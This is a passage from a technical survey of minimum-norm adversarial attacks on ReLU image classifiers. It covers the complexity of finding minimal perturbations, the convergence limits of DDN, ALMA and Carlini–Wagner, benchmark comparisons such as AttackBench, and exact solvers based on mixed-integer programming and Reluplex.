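Complexity theorists study whether a cleverer method can avoid this explosion. A problem is in the class NP if a computer can check a proof of a "yes" answer in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP. A polynomial-time algorithm for any one of them would give one for every problem in NP, which would mean P = NP, and most researchers think that is false.

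Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, state that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, repaired flaws in the original proof and showed that the problem is already NP-hard for one hidden layer and one output. The ReLUs make the problem hard. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) explains that if the neurons output their sums unchanged, verification is a linear program, which can be solved in polynomial time. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) proves that verification remains hard on any set of inputs that contains an open set, such as a Euclidean ball around x, however small.

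These results concern verification in general, whereas Marro and Lombardi (2023), in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, study the attack itself. They ask whether a ReLU classifier gives a different answer for some input within ε of a given one. They prove that this question is NP-complete in the maximum norm and, as a corollary, in other norms, including the Euclidean norm. Their proof translates logical formulas into networks, so that an adversarial example corresponds to an assignment of true and false that satisfies the formula. The theorem holds for inputs of fixed precision, so rounding pixels to 256 levels doesn't make the problem easy.

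A lower bound asserts that no adversarial example exists within ε. Marro and Lombardi note that deciding whether this is true is coNP-complete. A successful attack proves that an adversarial example exists, and a single forward pass can check it. But unless NP equals coNP, some true lower bounds have no proof that can be checked in polynomial time. In those cases, an attack might find the exact minimum and still have no short proof that no closer example exists.

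Training a robust network is even harder. Marro and Lombardi prove that deciding whether any weights give every nearby input the same answer is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, even for a single training input. Under a standard conjecture, such problems stay hard even for a computer that could solve any NP problem instantly. Marro and Lombardi offer this as a reason why attacks keep defeating new defences.

### An approximate answer is hard too

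An attack's error could be bounded without finding the exact minimum, for example by guaranteeing that its perturbation is never more than twice the minimum size. But Weng and colleagues prove that such a guarantee is also hard to obtain when a perturbation's size is the sum of the absolute changes.

Their proof uses set cover, the problem of finding the fewest sets that together contain every element of a collection. In a small example, six elements are arranged in two rows and three columns, and each row and each column is a set. The network's input has five pixels, one per set, all starting at zero. Raising a pixel above 0.8 selects its set, and the network's answer changes only when the selected sets contain all six elements. Selecting both rows takes a total change of just over 1.6, while selecting all three columns takes just over 2.4.

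An attack that has reached the three columns can't improve by small steps. Lowering any column's pixel below 0.8 leaves two elements uncovered, and raising a row's pixel only adds to the distance until that pixel also passes 0.8. The distance the attack finds is therefore 1.5 times the minimum. With two rows and ten columns, it would be five times the minimum.

The known limits on approximating set cover also apply here. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an answer within a factor of (1 − o(1)) ln n of the minimum, where n is the number of hidden neurons and o(1) vanishes as n grows. For 10,000 neurons, ln n is about 9.2, but the theorem describes how the factor grows with n and doesn't set its value for any particular n. Under a stronger assumption about how hard logical formulas are to solve, even some algorithms with much longer running times can't guarantee such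 an answer.

Weng and colleagues wanted a lower bound, but the theorem also applies to attacks. If an attack were guaranteed to find a perturbation at most α times as long as the shortest one, dividing the length it found by α would give a lower bound within a factor of α of the true minimum.

They state the result only for this norm. The same construction gives a weaker limit for the Euclidean norm, where raising k pixels by nearly 1 each is a change of size about √k instead of k. No polynomial-time algorithm can then guarantee a factor of about √(ln n), which is 3 for n = 10,000 neurons.

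### What hardness leaves open for trained networks

All these theorems concern the worst network anybody could construct. Marro and Lombardi choose networks that encode formulas, whether or not training would ever produce them, and they consider average-case proofs very difficult in this setting. It's quite possible that the nearest adversarial example is much easier to find on the networks people actually train.

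There is some reason to think that exact search is easier in practice than in the worst case. Katz and colleagues ran their solver on 45 networks for aircraft collision avoidance, each with 300 ReLUs. The solver proved several properties despite the 10⁹⁰ potential activation patterns, because many of the ReLUs never needed splitting into two cases. Weng and colleagues wrote in 2018 that a single input to such a network could still take a few hours. Marro and Lombardi's attacks came close to the exact minimum on small trained networks. They also list special cases that can be solved in polynomial time. For example, when a classifier thresholds a polynomial of degree two, an algorithm can either find an adversarial example or prove that there is none.

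A low-dimensional input also helps. Froese and colleagues describe an algorithm that lists every affine piece of the network in time that grows as n^((ℓ−1)d), for ℓ layers, at most n neurons in each hidden layer and d inputs. With one hidden layer of 1,000 neurons, that is on the order of 10⁶ pieces for two inputs and 10³⁰ for ten. They also show that, under a standard assumption, no algorithm does essentially better in the worst case. The approach is therefore useful for a controller with a few sensors but not for images.

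The theorems exclude a fast algorithm that guarantees a good factor on every network, but they still allow one that certifies a factor for each particular network and input, as long as some of those factors are poor.

### Convergence to a local solution

ALMA belongs to a family of algorithms with a well-developed convergence theory. Rony and colleagues cite textbooks on it by Dimitri Bertsekas and by Jorge Nocedal and Stephen Wright. The classical theorem is about one locally nearest point on the boundary. If the conditions below hold at that point, the search converges to it, and the multiplier converges to the value that balances distance against the constraint.

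| Condition | In ALMA's search | In a ReLU network |
|---|---|---|
| The constraint has continuous second derivatives near the solution | No effect | Fails where the solution lies on a kink |
| The constraint's gradient isn't zero at the solution | No effect | Can fail where the scores are flat |
| The distance curves upwards along the boundary | No effect | Holds inside an affine piece, where the boundary is flat |
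| The multiplier starts near its correct value and the penalty weight β is large enough | Both start at 1 for every image, and β stops rising after the first success | The correct values depend on the network and the image |
| Each inner minimisation comes close to its minimum | The attack takes one gradient step before changing the multiplier | Kinks can slow the inner minimisation |

Kinks matter because the nearest adversarial example can lie on one. Take two pixels p and q, start at (0, 0), and let the margin be the larger of 1 − p and 1 − q. The answer changes only once both pixels reach 1, so the nearest example is the corner (1, 1), at distance 1.41. The margin depends only on p on one side of the corner and only on q on the other, so neither gradient points along the diagonal from the start to the corner. A gradient search can still approach the corner by alternating between the two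 directions, but the classical theorem doesn't cover this case.

Some of ALMA's other changes do little harm. Smoothing the multiplier doesn't affect where it can settle, because it stays constant only when the newly computed slope P′ equals the old μ, which happens only at t = 0. The perturbation settles only where the pull of the distance cancels the pull of the penalty. So, pixel limits aside, if both settle, ALMA has reached the decision boundary at a point where the perturbation is parallel to the gradient, as at DDN's resting points. This doesn't show that ALMA settles within its fixed number of steps, but Rony and colleagues support the design with experiments.

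Even without any shortcuts, the textbook method can converge fully and still return an answer that is too large. In the one-dimensional example, the network is affine around both +1.0 and −0.3, and both points meet the conditions on the problem itself. With the margin as the constraint, the correct multiplier is 1 at the right boundary and 1/12 at the left one. A search that starts near +1.0 with a multiplier near 1 converges to +1.0, as the theorem guarantees, but this answer is 3.3 times too large.

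Stronger theorems guarantee the global minimum, but they assume that each inner minimisation finds its own global minimum, which for a network is again a non-convex problem.

### A lower bound that needs a global minimum

The multiplier suggests another route to a bound. Brau and colleagues describe ALMA as exploiting Lagrangian duality, a theory that does produce lower bounds. For any fixed μ ≥ 0, define

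q(μ) = min over all δ of ‖δ‖² + μ · m(x + δ).

At the nearest adversarial example the margin is zero, so the expression equals d(x)² there. The minimum over all δ can't be larger than this value, so q(μ) ≤ d(x)² for every μ. This inequality is weak duality, and it requires neither convexity nor smoothness. Whenever q(μ) is positive, its square root is a certified lower bound on d(x).

The expression is guaranteed to give a lower bound only if it is minimized over all δ. In the one-dimensional example, a search that settles at +1.0 balances the squared distance with a multiplier of μ = 2, and the expression there equals 1. Treating that value as a lower bound would imply that no adversarial example is closer than 1.0, but there is one at −0.3. The search found only a local minimum. The global minimum for μ = 2 is at u = −12, where the expression equals −136.8. This is a valid lower bound on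 the true squared distance of 0.09, but it is useless because a squared distance can't be negative.

The best multiplier is about 0.073, for which q is 0.0714 and the certified lower bound is 0.267. Compared with the attack's 1.0, this gives a certified error factor of 3.7, close to the true 3.3. Non-convex problems commonly have a gap between the best dual bound and the true minimum, but here it is small. This multiplier is far from the one at which the attack settles, and using it requires a proof that no point anywhere has a lower value.

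Gradient descent can't supply such a proof, since it stops at any point where the gradient vanishes. The exception is a network with a known curvature bound small enough to make the inner problem convex, because every local minimum is then global. ALMA never computes q. Rony and colleagues say augmented Lagrangian methods have the advantage of not explicitly solving the dual problem, which can be intractable or unstable when the problem isn't convex.

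### The slow attack has no proof to give up

In the Carlini–Wagner objective, ‖δ‖² + c · max(m(x + δ), 0), the penalty is zero at every adversarial example, so the global minimum can't exceed d(x)², whatever the weight c. In the one-dimensional example, the minimum equals d(x)², which is 0.09, for any weight above about 0.092. If the optimiser found that minimum, the attack would return both the right answer and a matching lower bound.

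When it starts at the input with a weight of 2, it goes to +1.0 instead, where the objective is 1. Larger weights also lead there. Neither the search over weights nor the random starts can show that a minimum is global.

A larger budget doesn't help either. An attack can miss a pocket of errors after evaluating 90,000 points, just as it can after 100. The number of passes, 180,000, is also the same for every network, so the attack runs in polynomial time, as DDN and ALMA do, and the hardness theorems apply to all three. The extra passes may well find a shorter perturbation on a given image, but they don't prove how short it could be, so the faster attacks lose no guarantee by using fewer passes.

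## Experiments that compare attacks with one another

Running two attacks on the same image can prove that one of them overshot the minimal distance. If one attack returns 0.50 and another finds an adversarial example at 0.35, the minimal distance is at most 0.35, and the 0.50 is at least 43% too large. The comparison does not bound the error of the 0.35. Most measurements of DDN, ALMA and the Carlini–Wagner attack are comparisons like this, so researchers know much more about the error of the weaker attacks than about the error of the best one.

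### DDN against Carlini–Wagner and DeepFool

In 2018, Rony and colleagues tested DDN against the two older attacks on one undefended network for each of three datasets, with 1,000 images per dataset. The Carlini–Wagner attack could run for its full 9 × 10,000 iterations, and DeepFool for at most 100. The mean distances below cover only successful attacks, while the medians count each failure as the distance to a uniform grey image. Run times are for all 1,000 images on one graphics card. DeepFool has no comparable run time because it ran on an ordinary processor, one image at a time.

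| Dataset | Attack | Success | Mean distance | Median distance | Run time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Carlini–Wagner, 9 × 10,000 | 100% | 1.3961 | 1.4121 | 14 minutes |
| MNIST | DeepFool | 75.4% | 1.9685 | 2.2909 | – |
| MNIST | DDN, 100 | 100% | 1.4563 | 1.4506 | 1.5 seconds |
| MNIST | DDN, 1,000 | 100% | 1.4240 | 1.4342 | 15 seconds |
| CIFAR-10 | Carlini–Wagner, 9 × 10,000 | 100% | 0.1543 | 0.1453 | 30 minutes |
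| CIFAR-10 | DeepFool | 99.7% | 0.1796 | 0.1497 | – |
| CIFAR-10 | DDN, 100 | 100% | 0.1503 | 0.1333 | 5 seconds |
| CIFAR-10 | DDN, 1,000 | 100% | 0.1480 | 0.1317 | 48 seconds |
| ImageNet | Carlini–Wagner, 9 × 10,000 | 100% | 0.4692 | 0.3980 | 35 hours |
| ImageNet | DeepFool | 98.5% | 0.3800 | 0.2655 | – |
| ImageNet | DDN, 100 | 99.6% | 0.3831 | 0.3227 | 10 minutes |
| ImageNet | DDN, 1,000 | 100% | 0.3617 | 0.3188 | 1.6 hours |

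On MNIST, DDN's perturbations were on average 2.0% longer than those of the slow Carlini–Wagner attack after 1,000 iterations, and 4.3% longer after 100. On CIFAR-10, the Carlini–Wagner perturbations were 4% longer than those from the longest DDN run, and on ImageNet they were 30% longer. Both attacks succeeded on all 1,000 ImageNet images, which proves that the Carlini–Wagner attack's average distance, after 35 hours of computation, was at least 1.3 times the average minimal distance.

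On MNIST, DeepFool's mean perturbation norm was 38% higher than DDN's, even though it excludes the quarter of the digits on which DeepFool failed. On ImageNet, however, DeepFool had the lowest median of the three attacks, and DDN's median was 20% higher than DeepFool's.

Part of that 20% may come from rounding. Rony and colleagues rounded DDN's images to 256 levels in every iteration, and they describe this step only for DDN. Their ImageNet network takes images of 299 by 299 pixels in three colours, or 268,203 values. A perturbation of length 0.2655 spread evenly over all of them would change each value by about 0.0005, an eighth of one level, and rounding would erase it. DDN was therefore solving a harder problem, and nobody can tell from these figures how much of the gap comes from rounding and how much from error in the search.

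The Carlini–Wagner attack depends heavily on long runs. Rony and colleagues also tested it with only 100 iterations in total, using settings tuned for each dataset. On ImageNet, its perturbations then had an average norm of 0.99 with a single penalty weight and 1.58 with a search over four weights, compared with 0.38 for DDN with the same number of iterations.

When the attacks had to produce a particular wrong class, Carlini and Wagner's slower attack did slightly better than DDN on small images. Averaged over all nine wrong classes, DDN's perturbations were 0.2% longer on MNIST and 2.5% longer on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, DDN's perturbations were shorter, with an average length of 0.84 against 0.96, but Rony and colleagues took the 0.96 from Carlini and Wagner's original paper instead of rerunning the attack on their own images.

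The most informative part of the study is a test on defended networks, because in that test Rony and colleagues also recorded the shortest perturbation that any of the three attacks found for each image. Aleksander Madry's group had trained two of the networks on adversarial examples from PGD, and Rony and colleagues trained two others on examples from DDN.

| Network | Carlini–Wagner, mean | DDN (1,000 iterations), mean | Shortest of the three, mean |
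|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, undefended | 1.396 | 1.424 | 1.378 |
| MNIST, trained with PGD | 2.081 | 1.844 | 1.692 |
| MNIST, trained with DDN | 2.518 | 2.487 | 2.450 |
| CIFAR-10, undefended | 0.134 | 0.143 | 0.128 |
| CIFAR-10, trained with PGD | 0.691 | 0.673 | 0.660 |
| CIFAR-10, trained with DDN | 0.886 | 0.869 | 0.860 |

The shortest-of-three average is below both attacks' averages in every row, so each attack found longer perturbations than necessary on some images of every network. On the PGD-trained MNIST network, the Carlini–Wagner average was 23% too long and DDN's was about 9% (the figure is approximate because DDN failed on 0.4% of the images). On the undefended CIFAR-10 network, which is larger than the one in the earlier test, DDN's average was 12% too long and Carlini–Wagner's was 5%. All these figures are lower bounds on the error, because the shortest of the three perturbations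 may itself be too long.

The choice of attack also changes how robust a network appears. At a perturbation size of 1.5, the PGD-trained MNIST network kept its answer on 73.0% of images under the Carlini–Wagner attack and 69.9% under DDN. It kept its answer under all three attacks on 67.3% of images.

### ALMA against DDN, FMN and Carlini–Wagner

In 2020, Rony and colleagues ran a broader comparison for ALMA on ten networks, seven of them adversarially trained. It included two attacks by Croce and Hein: the fast adaptive boundary attack (FAB) and APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step length. Rony and colleagues turned APGD into a minimum-norm attack by bisecting over ε. The figures below are geometric means over the networks for each dataset, and the pass counts are for CIFAR-10.

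| Attack | Passes | Success on MNIST | Median, MNIST | Median, CIFAR-10 | Median, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner, 9 × 10,000 | 156,160 | 40.2% | undefined | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| DDN, 1,000 | 2,000 | 99.8% | 1.61 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| FMN, 1,000 | 2,000 | 96.0% | 1.77 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| FAB, 1,000 | 12,001 | 96.3% | 1.77 | 0.41 | 0.35 |
| APGD with bisection | 10,666 | 100.0% | 2.52 | 0.38 | 0.34 |
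| ALMA, 100 | 200 | 99.7% | 2.38 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| ALMA, 1,000 | 2,000 | 100% | 1.61 | 0.38 | 0.35 |

The Carlini–Wagner figure for MNIST comes from a single network trained to optimise certified bounds. On that network, the attack found adversarial examples for only 3% of the images, while ALMA with 1,000 iterations found one for every image. Raising the Carlini–Wagner limit from 1,000 to 10,000 iterations per weight increased the average success rate only from 40.19% to 40.20%.

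ALMA and DDN tied on MNIST, but DDN's median perturbation was about 11% larger on CIFAR-10 and 43% larger on ImageNet. If these runs kept DDN's rounding step, that step explains some of the ImageNet gap, as before. Reducing the number of iterations hurts ALMA more than DDN, at least on MNIST, where going from 1,000 iterations to 100 raised ALMA's median by 48%, to 2.38, and DDN's only from 1.61 to 1.86.

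ALMA isn't always the best either. APGD found slightly shorter perturbations on ImageNet, though it used six times as many passes, and it narrowly beat ALMA on two of the four MNIST networks. In a separate comparison from 2021, *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* reports that FMN performs about as well as the leading Euclidean attacks. Every attack in that comparison made at least 1,000 forward passes, and in one version of the test each had 10 to 16 tries per image with different settings or starting points.

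### AttackBench and its optimality score

People presenting a new attack ran all of these comparisons and chose the networks, settings and budgets. Cinà and colleagues built AttackBench to compare attacks under the same conditions. It covers 20 attacks in 102 implementations, taken from six public libraries and from the original developers' code. Each may use at most 2,000 passes per image, and a wrapper around the network counts them and keeps the best adversarial example. For fixed-size attacks, AttackBench searches for the smallest ε at which they succeed.

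The benchmark ranks attacks by how close they come to the best result of the whole pool. For each image, Cinà and colleagues take the shortest perturbation that any attack found. These distances give the pool its own curve of robust accuracy against ε. Let ε₀ be the size at which the pool's curve reaches zero, R the accuracy on unaltered images, and A the area under a curve from 0 to ε₀. The optimality score is

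(R · ε₀ − A of the attack) / (R · ε₀ − A of the pool).

An attack that matches the pool on every image scores 1, or 100%, and one that never succeeds within ε₀ scores 0. Cinà and colleagues average the score over all networks for a dataset.

The score differs from a percentage error. For example, suppose the shortest known distances for three images are 0.2, 0.5 and 1.0, so ε₀ is 1.0, and an attack returns 0.3, 0.5 and 1.4. The pool's distances are below ε₀ by 0.8, 0.5 and 0, totaling 1.3. The attack's are below it by 0.7, 0.5 and 0, totaling 1.2, so the score is 1.2/1.3, or 92%. The attack overshot by 50% on the first image and 40% on the third, but the 40% overshoot did not affect the score because the third image sets ε₀.

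A single very robust image can also push all the scores towards 100%. Suppose ε₀ is 10 because of one such image, and the pool's distance is 0.3 on each of a thousand other images. An attack that returns a distance of 0.6 on each of those thousand images has twice the pool's distance, but its score is still 9.4/9.7, or 97%.

In the Euclidean norm, DDN came first on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. On the five CIFAR-10 networks it scored 92.9%, level with APGD after rounding, and FMN came fifth with 90.8%. On the four ImageNet networks DDN beat a targeted version of APGD, which scored 98.1%. ALMA and the Carlini–Wagner attack were outside the top five on both datasets. On CIFAR-10 they were also outside the bottom five, so they scored between 40.6% and 90.8%. For ImageNet, Cinà and colleagues dropped some implementations that had done badly on CIFAR-10.

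The Carlini–Wagner attack had to fit its whole search over weights into 2,000 passes, so its rank is weak evidence of how the full version would perform. ALMA ran its normal 1,000 iterations, which take 2,000 passes, and its rank contradicts the ALMA paper, where it tied with or beat DDN on every dataset. The two studies used different networks and different measures, and either difference could explain part of the reversal. A ranking of attacks on one set of networks doesn't reliably hold on another.

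DDN won the CIFAR-10 comparison with a score of 92.9%. A score below 100% means that other attacks in the pool found shorter perturbations on some images, so DDN's perturbations on those images were not minimal.

Cinà and colleagues also found that implementations of the same attack can perform very differently. With perturbations measured by the sum of absolute changes, APGD scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10 in its original implementation and about 26% in another library. The other library starts from five random points instead of one, which used up the budget before the search could reach smaller perturbations. In the Euclidean norm on ImageNet, two versions of APGD scored 95.9% and 36.2%, apparently because they use different loss functions. One library's Carlini–Wagner attack runs two backward passes per iteration when one is enough. DeepFool succeeded on 98.6% of CIFAR-10 images in one library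 and on 84.9% in another, which used five times as many backward passes.

*Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) therefore warns against using library code without validating it. A large attack distance may mean that the network is robust, that the algorithm is weak or that a parameter is badly set.

AttackBench is a fairer test than the earlier ones, but it isn't fully independent. Its authors include Jérôme Rony, the lead developer of DDN and ALMA, and Maura Pintor and Battista Biggio, who developed FMN.

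### Ensembles with larger budgets

No attack found the shortest perturbation for every image, so one can run several and keep the shortest result for each. In *Adversarial Frontiers* (July 2026), Scionis and colleagues worked out how to divide a fixed number of passes among the attacks. Pintor and Biggio are also authors of this paper, and most of the attack code comes from Rony's library. The study used 30 defended networks, 20 for CIFAR-10 and 10 for ImageNet, with 1,000 images for each network. Scionis and colleagues chose the combinations of attacks on 17 of these networks and tested them on the other 13.

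Their Euclidean pool contains ALMA, DDN, FMN, two minimum-norm versions of APGD with different losses, and two primal-dual attacks. The primal-dual attacks update the perturbation together with a multiplier for the misclassification constraint but, despite their name, return no dual lower bound. Each run can use up to 1,000 passes. Most attacks can also run from five random starting points, and all can target each of the nine most likely wrong classes. A greedy procedure starts with no attacks and repeatedly adds the extra passes that raise the average optimality score most per pass, until the total reaches 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 passes.

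In the Euclidean norm, the procedure gave ALMA its full 1,000 passes at every budget and gave DDN none. It also left out FMN. The rest of the 4,000 passes went to a primal-dual attack (1,400) and the two versions of APGD (1,600).

The two studies measure different things, which may explain why this result looks like the opposite of AttackBench's ranking. AttackBench scores each attack alone, while the greedy procedure credits an attack only for perturbations that the attacks already in the ensemble haven't matched. A very good attack can receive no credit if its successes overlap with ALMA's. The networks also differ, since AttackBench includes undefended ones. DDN's absence from the ensemble therefore doesn't prove that it is less accurate than ALMA on a typical image.

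Scionis and colleagues used AutoAttack, the standard tool for ranking defences, as a reference. AutoAttack runs four attacks in sequence at a fixed ε: APGD with two different losses, FAB, and the Square attack, which searches at random and needs no gradients. It doesn't return distances, so they ran it at ten values of ε and joined the results with straight lines to get a curve. Where the true curve bends upwards, the straight lines run above it, which slightly lowers AutoAttack's optimality score.

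With 4,000 passes, the Euclidean ensemble already matched or beat AutoAttack's optimality score on 12 of the 13 held-out networks. The exception was a network trained against changes to a few pixels, on which AutoAttack scored 99.99% and the ensemble 99.86%. AutoAttack averaged 97.1% over the 13 networks, and the ensemble averaged 98.8%.

The results at a single ε are easier to interpret. On one ImageNet network at ε = 3.0, AutoAttack left 20.3% of the 1,000 images correctly classified, while the ensemble left 16.8% after 4,000 passes and 15.5% after 12,000. AutoAttack must therefore have missed an adversarial example within the permitted size for at least 48 images. It used only about 2,200 passes per image on this network, because it stops once an image is misclassified. At the standard ε, the ensemble was at least as strong as AutoAttack on all 13 held-out networks in the Euclidean norm,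 but on only 5 of the 13 in the maximum norm, for which most of the networks had been trained.

Tripling the budget raised the average Euclidean score from 98.83% to 99.56%, which closed about 60% of the gap to the full pool. The score rose by 1.1 points for the sum of absolute changes and by 0.3 points for the maximum norm. But the pool scores 100% by definition, however far its perturbations are from the minimum. An ensemble must approach 100% as it includes more of the pool's runs, so the rising score doesn't show that the perturbations are approaching the minimum. Scionis and colleagues say that their frontiers are empirical and depend on the pool.

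### When every attack in the pool is wrong

Suppose a pool of attacks is tested on two images, and every attack returns a distance of 1.0 for the first and 2.0 for the second. These are also the pool's shortest distances, so ε₀ is 2.0 and every attack scores 100%. Now suppose the true minimal distances are 0.5 and 2.0. Every attack's perturbation is then twice as large as necessary on the first image, and a score computed from the true minima would be 67%. AttackBench would still report 100%, because no attack in the pool found the perturbation at 0.5.

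Agreement between attacks would be stronger evidence if they failed independently. If each of five attacks missed the nearest adversarial example on 20% of images, and these misses were independent, all five would miss it on only 0.03%. But nearly all the attacks in these pools follow gradients, and many start at the original image, so they can miss the same adversarial example. In the one-dimensional example, DeepFool, DDN and the Carlini–Wagner attack all missed the nearer boundary, so the results from a pool of those three would have agreed despite the error.

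Shared failures also occur on trained networks. The FMN paper describes most attacks as small variations on the same technique that tend to fail together. It cites a defence called Ensemble Diversity, against which PGD-type attacks all failed in a similar way. Scionis and colleagues warn that their pool contains only gradient-based attacks, so it can't faithfully evaluate defences that obscure their gradients.

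An attack may miss adversarial examples in the set it searches. In *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) barred APGD from making large changes to single pixel values. APGD's success rate on one network rose from 63.50% to 67.25%, even though the restriction only removed perturbations from the search set.

Comparisons between defences have the same weakness. Scionis and colleagues suggest rejecting a new defence early if its curve after 4,000 passes is below an established defence's curve after 12,000. More passes can only lower the new defence's curve, so it is certain to rank lower in that benchmark. They also conclude, for a pair of CIFAR-10 networks, that one is less robust than the other at every perturbation size. That doesn't follow, because both curves are upper bounds and the higher one may be further above its true curve. If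 the attacks find distances of 0.8 for one network and 1.0 for the other on the same image, the minimal distances could be 0.8 and 0.3.

On another CIFAR-10 network, AutoAttack and the ensembles with 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 passes all left 77.1% of the images correctly classified at a Euclidean perturbation size of 0.5, so a few thousand more passes with the same methods probably would not change the figure. The true robust accuracy could still be lower if all of these attacks miss the same adversarial examples.

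## Experiments that compare attacks with the exact minimum

An exact solver finds the minimal distance d(x) and proves that no closer adversarial example exists, so dividing the attack's distance a(x) by d(x) gives the attack's true error. Solvers finish only on small networks, where a single good attack overshoots the minimum by roughly 6% to 22% on average, and a pool of seven attacks by 2% to 4%. None of the three main studies tested DDN or ALMA or measured any attack's error in the Euclidean norm.

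### How a solver finds the minimum

In a ReLU network, only the ReLUs aren't linear. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, replace each ReLU with linear constraints and a switch v that can only be 0 or 1. If the ReLU receives z and outputs h, and z always lies between a negative number L and a positive number U, the constraints are

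h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ U · v, h ≤ z − L(1 − v).

The constraints force h to be zero when v = 0 and to equal z when v = 1. The solver minimises the size of the perturbation subject to these constraints and to the condition that the classifier errs. This kind of problem, with linear constraints and some whole-number variables, is called a mixed-integer program.

The one-dimensional network from earlier has the margin 1 − u − 13 · max(0, −u − 0.2) and a single ReLU, which receives z = −u − 0.2. An attack has already found an adversarial example at u = 1.0, so the solver only has to search between −1 and 1, where z lies between −1.2 and 0.8. With v = 0, the margin is 1 − u and reaches zero at u = 1.0. With v = 1, it is 3.6 + 12u and reaches zero at u = −0.3. These are the only two cases, so the minimal distance is 0.3, not the 1.0 that the attack found.

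Larger networks have too many cases to check one by one, so the solver starts by letting every v take any value between 0 and 1, which leaves an ordinary linear program. This relaxed problem allows every solution the real one does, so its minimum is a lower bound on d(x). In the example the bound is zero, because v = 0.5 allows h = 0.4 at u = 0, which would make the margin −4.2. The solver then picks one switch, solves the relaxed problem with it fixed at 0 and again with it fixed at 1, and splits each of these branches further in the same way. It drops a branch once that branch's lower bound exceeds the distance of the nearest adversarial example found so far. When no branches are left, that example is the nearest one that exists.

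The limits L and U largely determine how long this takes. A ReLU whose input can't change sign needs no switch. In the example, a search restricted to changes of at most 0.15 would keep z negative, so there would be nothing to split. Tjeng and colleagues compute rough limits for every ReLU and refine them only where the rough limits don't settle the sign. For one MNIST network with 4,804 ReLUs and pixel changes of at most 0.1, an average of 121 ReLUs still had inputs that could take either sign. For a network with the same architecture but different training, the average was 546, and the average time per image was 136 seconds instead of 3.5.

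Finding the minimum distance is harder than checking whether an adversarial example exists within a fixed distance, because no small ball limits the search in advance. *Partition-based formulations for mixed-integer optimization of trained ReLU neural networks* (2021) reports that minimising the sum of absolute changes was manageable only for the smaller MNIST networks. A good attack helps by finding an adversarial example whose distance the solver can use as the radius of a ball to search.

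Other solvers, such as Reluplex by Katz and colleagues, only determine whether an adversarial example exists within a given radius. Binary search can then narrow down the minimum distance, starting with zero as the lower limit and the attack distance as the upper limit. Each query tests the midpoint. If the solver finds an adversarial example, the upper limit is lowered, and if none exists, the lower limit is raised. With an attack distance of 0.042, six queries narrow the gap between the limits to less than 0.001.

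The minimum is exact only for the solver's model of the network. That model doesn't reproduce the rounding in the running network's arithmetic, so the two have slightly different decision boundaries. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) uses this difference to find adversarial inputs that a complete verifier misses.

### Reluplex against Carlini–Wagner

*Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (Carlini, Katz and colleagues, 2017), the first of the three studies, tested an MNIST network with three layers of 24 neurons and 97% accuracy, as well as an adversarially trained version. Ten images were each attacked toward all nine wrong classes, giving 90 cases per setting. The attack was Carlini–Wagner, adapted to the maximum norm and to the sum of absolute changes. Reluplex was then used in a binary search for closer adversarial examples, to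 a precision of 0.001. The averages below cover only the cases Reluplex finished.

| Network and norm | Cases solved | Carlini–Wagner, mean | Exact, mean | Average reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, maximum norm | 38 of 90 | 0.042 | 0.038 | 11.6% |
| Ordinary, sum of changes | 6 of 90 | 1.94 | 1.73 | 34.9% |
| Adversarially trained, maximum norm | 81 of 90 | 0.211 | 0.193 | 11.6% |
| Adversarially trained, sum of changes | 64 of 90 | 6.44 | 6.36 | 6.3% |

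The last column is the average of the reductions in each case, so it differs from the ratio of the two means. Carlini and colleagues disregard the setting with only six solved cases. For the other settings, they say the attack comes within 6.6% to 13% of the optimum, which matches the table if each reduction is a percentage of the attack's distance.

In many cases the error was much larger, and the nearest adversarial example was 30% or 40% closer than the one the attack found. For one image of a 9 on the adversarially trained network, it was 21% to 47% closer, depending on the target class. At 47%, the attack's perturbation was 1.9 times as large as necessary.

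Carlini and colleagues traced the most extreme cases to the start of the search. As in the one-dimensional example, but now on a trained network, the gradient led away from the nearest adversarial example and the attack settled in a worse local minimum. Gradient descent found the nearest example after a small step toward it from the original image, but random steps didn't help much.

Unlike attack distances, exact distances can also distinguish a defence that moves adversarial examples further away from one that only hides them from an attack. Reluplex finished 35 cases on both networks in the maximum norm. In these cases, adversarial training raised the average minimal distance from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2, so it did move adversarial examples further away on average. In 7 cases, however, the nearest example was closer on the defended network.

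### Mixed-integer programming and the examples PGD misses

On small MNIST networks with 20 neurons per hidden layer, Tjeng and colleagues' exact solver found minimal distances in the maximum norm two to three orders of magnitude faster than Reluplex. They took the Reluplex times from a paper by Weng and colleagues, so different hardware may explain part of the speedup, but it is unlikely to account for a factor of 100.

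They ran PGD at a fixed perturbation size in the maximum norm and counted the images on which it failed although an adversarial example existed. They didn't measure how far an attack's distance was from the minimum. For four versions of one MNIST network, each trained to resist a different perturbation size, the solver determined whether each test image had an adversarial example, usually in a few seconds and always within the limit of 20 minutes. Excluding the images that the network already misclassified gives PGD's miss rate among the vulnerable ones.

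| Permitted change per pixel | Wrong without attack | Wrong under PGD | Exact figure | Vulnerable images PGD missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% | 11% |
| 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% | 18% |
| 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% | 21% |
| 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% | 43% |

A miss rate of 43% can occur even when the error in distance is small. If the nearest adversarial example is at distance 0.399 and the nearest one PGD can find is at 0.401, PGD fails at a permitted size of 0.4, although its distance is only 0.5% too large. Tjeng and colleagues found that PGD's misses were most common on images whose minimal distance was close to the permitted size.

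### Seven attacks and the UG100 dataset

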